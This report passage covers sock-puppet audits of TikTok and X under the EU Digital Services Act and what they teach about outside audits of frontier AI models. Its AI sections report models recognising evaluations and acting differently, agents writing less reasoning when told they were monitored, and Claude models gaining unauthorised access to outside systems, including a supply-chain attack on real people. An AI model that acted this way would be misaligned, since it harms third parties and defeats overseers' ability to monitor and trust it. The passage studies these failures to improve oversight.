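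Some researchers have gone to court instead of waiting for a regulator. Courts can act in weeks, which makes them much more useful for research on an election than a regulator that can take a year. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, wanted public data from X to study the German election of February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide access at once, in an emergency ruling that X contested. In February 2026 the city's appeal court ordered X to give the group data about Hungary's upcoming election.

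Other researchers can't be sure how far they can rely on this. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the EU's own courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaking the Act, or whether only the Commission can enforce it against them. Dutch courts have let Bits of Freedom enforce the rule on feeds without profiling, which suggests that national judges may accept such claims.

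### What the data could settle

The delegated act gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests (in which a company gives random groups of users different versions of a feature) and logs of changes to moderation systems. Almost all disputes about puppet audits concern one of these types of data.

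With exposure histories, researchers could estimate what real people see far more precisely than with a few accounts. In the earlier example, where 30% of a feed is AI-generated, ten puppets with 500 videos each give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the within-account correlation is 0.2. At the same correlation, a random sample of 10,000 users with 500 videos each gives an effective sample of 5,000,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.2), or about 49,600, and a margin of 0.4 points.

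The histories would also show how many people behave like a given puppet. The test accounts in *The Looks Trap*, for example, posed as 13-year-old boys and lingered on videos about appearance and muscle building. A researcher could use the histories to count the real boys who linger on such videos, and would not have to show any child a video.

Experimental results would be the most useful data for measuring amplification. If TikTok keeps a random group of users on a feed without personalisation, a researcher could compare that group's views of AI-generated videos with everyone else's, as Huszár and colleagues did for politicians' tweets. The researcher would have to label a sample of the videos independently, because many AI videos have no platform tag.

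Article 40 covers access to data, but it doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment for researchers. If TikTok has never run one, it can answer that the data don't exist. A company could also avoid awkward results by not running the test.

### What puppets still do better

Researchers who work with a company's data have to trust that the data are complete. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, those who had shown no clear political leaning. Researchers had used the dataset for more than a year. An Italian academic found the error by comparing it with another report Facebook had published. A puppet records what appeared on the screen independently of the company, so it can provide a similar check.

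Researchers could check each method against the other. Mosnar and colleagues requested their puppets' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes were missing. A team with vetted access could similarly check whether the company's exposure log for each puppet lists every video the puppet recorded. If a tenth of the videos were missing, the researchers would have reason to doubt the logs of real users too.

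Sock-puppet audits are also faster than data requests, and the company gets no notice of them. The portal publishes a summary of every reasoned request, including the topic and the platform. This is good for transparency, but a company that reads about a planned study of self-harm videos can change its system before researchers examine any later data.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* is an example of puppets testing a specific legal duty. Article 28(2) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. To find out whether TikTok complies, the researchers ran three pairs of accounts for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interest, gender and location, and one declared itself a minor while the other declared itself an adult. Language models that can process video sorted the 7,095 recommended videos into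 four groups:

- formal advertisements, which a customer pays TikTok to distribute
- other commercial videos that the creator has disclosed as such, for example a paid partnership with a brand
- commercial videos that the creator should have disclosed and didn't
- videos with no commercial purpose

The models also identified the subject of each commercial video, and the researchers counted how often it matched the account's interest. A high match rate suggests profiling.

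The minors' accounts saw few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling, so TikTok appeared to comply with Article 28(2). The other commercial videos closely matched the minors' interests, with an effect five to eight times stronger than the researchers found for formal advertisements shown to adults. The match was strongest for undisclosed advertising. TikTok can show minors such videos without breaking Article 28(2) because the DSA counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it.

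The evidence for compliance is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The three minors' accounts were shown few formal advertisements, so the audit could easily have missed a modest amount of profiling. By the effective-sample formula, with a correlation of 0.05, three accounts are equivalent to at most 60 independent videos, however many they are shown. The effect for other commercial content is large, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

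A recommender that has learned that a girl likes make-up will show her make-up videos, and some of them will be covert advertisements. *The DSA's Blind Spot* attributes the pattern to the ordinary recommendation system, and nothing in the audit suggests that TikTok deliberately aims hidden advertising at children. The paper proposes widening the legal definition of advertising to include influencers' and brands' own posts, and extending the ban on profiling minors to cover them.

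TikTok's internal data alone couldn't have produced this finding. The company knows which videos people paid it to promote and which ones creators disclosed as ads. It has no reliable record of advertising that creators hid, so a person or a model had to review the videos to identify it. Vetted access would have helped show how many real minors see such videos.

### Does Article 40 protect test accounts?

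Article 40 does not mention test accounts, and it is difficult to read a right to use them into the text. The public-data route covers what is "publicly accessible" on a service. Each post in a sock puppet's feed may be public, but the selection of posts, which auditors of recommender systems want to study, is not, because only that account can see it.

X's action plan comes closest to protecting auditors. If X carries it out, eligible researchers will be able to scrape public posts without breaching its terms. As the Commission summarises it, this permission doesn't cover accounts with invented names, so X could presumably still delete a sock-puppet account and ban whoever made it. On other platforms, auditors depend on the general law on contracts, hacking and fraud.

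Other parts of the DSA push companies to remove fake accounts. Article 34 requires them to consider how "inauthentic use" of their services affects systemic risks, and in December 2026 the Commission alleged, among other things, that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Systems that detect those accounts may also detect an auditor's.

Vetted researchers might be able to get test accounts from the platform itself. The delegated act lets a coordinator choose how the platform provides data, including through methods the platform must set up for the purpose. Researchers could ask for accounts with a specified age and viewing history, along with a record of what the recommender shows them. The company might object that it doesn't already have such data, and no coordinator appears to have ruled on this. Even if the request succeeded, the company would know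 which accounts belonged to the researchers, so they would still want a few it didn't know about.

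## What do these audits teach about outside audits of frontier AI?

Most outsiders who test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have only black-box access, like researchers running puppets on TikTok. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators get the same access as the public. Unlike social media platforms, AI developers often invite a few outsiders to test their models before release. These evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes funding.

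### How much should a tester see?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case that auditors need to do more than query a model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access gives auditors the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and lets them train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers materials such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

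The objections to black-box testing of AI models also apply to feeds. Testers can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying and can miss rare failures. They also can't examine a system's components separately, so they can't tell whether a harmless answer came from a well-behaved model or from a filter that blocked a harmful answer. Pecher and colleagues had the same problem with vaccine videos on TikTok, because they couldn't tell whether the ranking or a rule against misinformation was keeping the videos out of feeds.

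Deeper access would probably reveal more about a language model than about a feed. Auditors learned little about ranking from X's published code because the trained model and the data were missing. A language model's behaviour is mostly in its weights, so a tester who can experiment on those doesn't need live data on millions of users. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

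The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the code's wording.

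| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

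The time auditors get with a model also matters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to resist giving evaluators this much access. Evaluators who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learn things that would help an attacker, and those who work for several companies could carry secrets between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators run experiments through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. The DSA's rules set similar safeguards for vetted researchers. Charnock and colleagues concede that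 some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels. They say the highest level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't yet feasible.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates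 AI models. Outsiders querying the public model would have had almost no chance of discovering the fourth incident.

### When a model recognises the test

Platforms remove puppets they detect and may quietly show suspicious accounts a different feed. An AI model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them they were being monitored.

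The 96% doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) quotes a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own report on the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, tools that read the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect.

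Research is mixed on how much reasoning about being tested changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites an experiment on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers.

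Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity that a tester would want to know:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a model schemes against its developers in 5% of test runs, and the safety standard allows up to 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in ordinary use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model fails a standard that it appeared to meet. More test runs would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

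If models suppress a behaviour when they recognise a test, a claim that the behaviour stays below a safety limit can be false, as in the example. Estimates of how often a model does something also become less reliable, but a finding that it can do something still holds for the conditions of the test. Small sock-puppet audits have similar limits.

A realistic test is harder to build for a model than for a puppet. An auditor can give a puppet a real person's viewing history, but the task may reveal to an AI model that it is being evaluated. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. But if developers later used the model for the same work, the task would raise the same suspicion, and the test would still represent ordinary use.

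A model's bad behaviour also matters when it believes it is in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

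Deeper access also helps auditors detect when a model recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic tool that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Feed auditors have no comparable way to check whether TikTok has marked an account as fake. Testers without internal access can still present the same task in a test-like form and an ordinary-looking one and compare the results, much as feed auditors compare a sock puppet with a control account.

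These findings weaken one argument for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the results of such testing as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the system treats the tester like any other user. The paper's claims that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs and carries less risk than deeper access still seem right.

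### Posing as a teenager to a chatbot

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using the finished product through an ordinary account, because their messages then reach the chatbot in the same way as anyone else's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised that it would alert parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on media.

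In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parent accounts received no alerts. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others became worse after the launch.

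A dozen accounts are enough for this finding, because if conversations like these triggered an alert a quarter of the time, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of the 12 accounts triggered one. OpenAI could object, as TikTok does, that new accounts run by adults don't behave like real teenagers. A system that looks for changes over several weeks might also respond differently to an older account, but a teenager who had just signed up would have the same problem. The test can't show how many teenagers have such conversations.

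Other researchers send messages through an API, an interface that lets software use a model directly. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot APIs. In about half, an added instruction told the chatbot that the user was 13–17 and to prioritise the user's safety. This makes it easy to compare many models, but an API has no parental alerts to test and may lack the app's other safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used both methods in 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds to ChatGPT, then sent the same requests repeatedly through the API and judged more than half of the 1,200 responses to be harmful.

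Researchers have also tested companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, without the companies' help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used the public interfaces to hold simulated conversations, including suicidal crises, with personas and prompts that mental health practitioners had reviewed. Companies seem to find such tests useful too. Ticong's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test rivals' chatbots, although Meta forbids fake accounts on Facebook.

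These tests could borrow more from puppet audits. The institute's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from other changes OpenAI made in the same weeks. Sending the same messages at the same time from accounts registered as teenagers and as adults would isolate the effect of declared age. Morosini and colleagues list chatbots among the personalised systems their method is meant to help audit.

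### What has no counterpart in a feed

A chatbot has no chronological feed or pool of uploads, so this report's definition of amplification doesn't apply to it. Testers can compare a model with its predecessor or with a copy that lacks safeguards. These comparisons show the effect of a change, but they don't provide a neutral level of harmful advice to measure the product against.

Some harms from AI need only one output. The harm from dieting videos may build up over hundreds of them, whereas one set of working instructions for a weapon could be enough for someone who wants to build it. A single bad answer is therefore stronger evidence of a problem in an AI test than in a feed audit, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. An audit of 3,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of missing the problem, and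 testers would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If teenagers held ten million such conversations a week, about 1,000 would include dangerous advice.

Testing an AI model can itself be dangerous. A sock puppet usually does no more harm than adding to a video's view count, but AISI's agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. The tighter controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack.

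### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can cause this without releasing a new model, by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or routing some users to a different model. Feed auditors face the same problem when TikTok or YouTube changes its software between audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change, with software checking for changes between full audits.

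An AI audit should be easier to repeat than a feed audit. Nobody can recreate TikTok as it was in July 2024, with the same videos and users, but a developer can keep an old model and let outsiders query it again. Charnock and colleagues argue for this kind of stable access because independent replication depends on it. The developer would also need to preserve the filters and instructions around the model.

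An AI audit can also fail by covering the wrong system. Developers keep internal models and customised versions for particular clients, and some may be riskier than the public product. A puppet audit can ignore unreleased software because nobody sees its feed, but an unreleased AI model can do damage inside the company. Anthropic's incidents all happened during tests.

### Protection for uninvited testers

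Red teaming a chatbot, which means trying to make it misbehave, usually breaks its terms of use, and the company can close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow established rules for reporting security flaws, and not to close their accounts. The promise not to sue resembles an earlier proposal for people who study social media platforms.

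The main dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that judgement for themselves, and Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change. A company has a reason to call research bad faith when the findings embarrass it, which is also when the researcher most needs protection.

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to adopt such protections for auditors who follow agreed practices. The EU code of practice offers some of this protection. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as responsible disclosure. The promise seems to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so an outside researcher using a fake teenage account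 may have no protection.

Developers can fairly object that a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. The objection is stronger for AI models than for feeds, because someone who defeats a model's safeguards may obtain working attack code, while a sock-puppet audit yields only a list of videos. But it's a poor reason to ban tests of whether a chatbot warns parents about a suicidal child. A safe harbour could protect such tests broadly and require prior approval for work on weapons or cyberattacks.

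### A right of access or an invitation?

The main rules on AI give outside researchers much less than Article 40 of the DSA does.

| Rule | What it offers outsiders | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40 of the DSA | Platform data, including internal data | A national regulator, for internal data |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Appropriate" access to test the models | The developer |
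| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published information about developers' safety practices | Nobody, because neither gives researchers a right to test |
| Paris declaration of November 2026 | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" | The developer, in practice |

The AI Act gives the European Commission more power than the code gives researchers. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it directly or through independent experts. That could lead to deeper scrutiny than an Article 40 request, but researchers can't start the process.

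The state laws also cover fewer kinds of harm. According to Brundage and colleagues, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, and the EU code covers them only partly. Persona tests of chatbots used by teenagers examine these harms, so outsiders may be the only independent check on them.

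Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November (Government.nl, 2026). Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep its present system of inviting evaluators and still honour that promise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Seven weeks before the signing, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

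Mandatory testing wouldn't by itself let outsiders choose what to test. Article 40 does, but its procedure is too slow to copy directly. A disputed request can take about 33 weeks. Less than half that time passed between AISI's test of Mythos 5 in July and Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 in November. A similar law for AI models would have to let researchers get approval in advance and test each new version as it appears, or require developers to keep old versions available.
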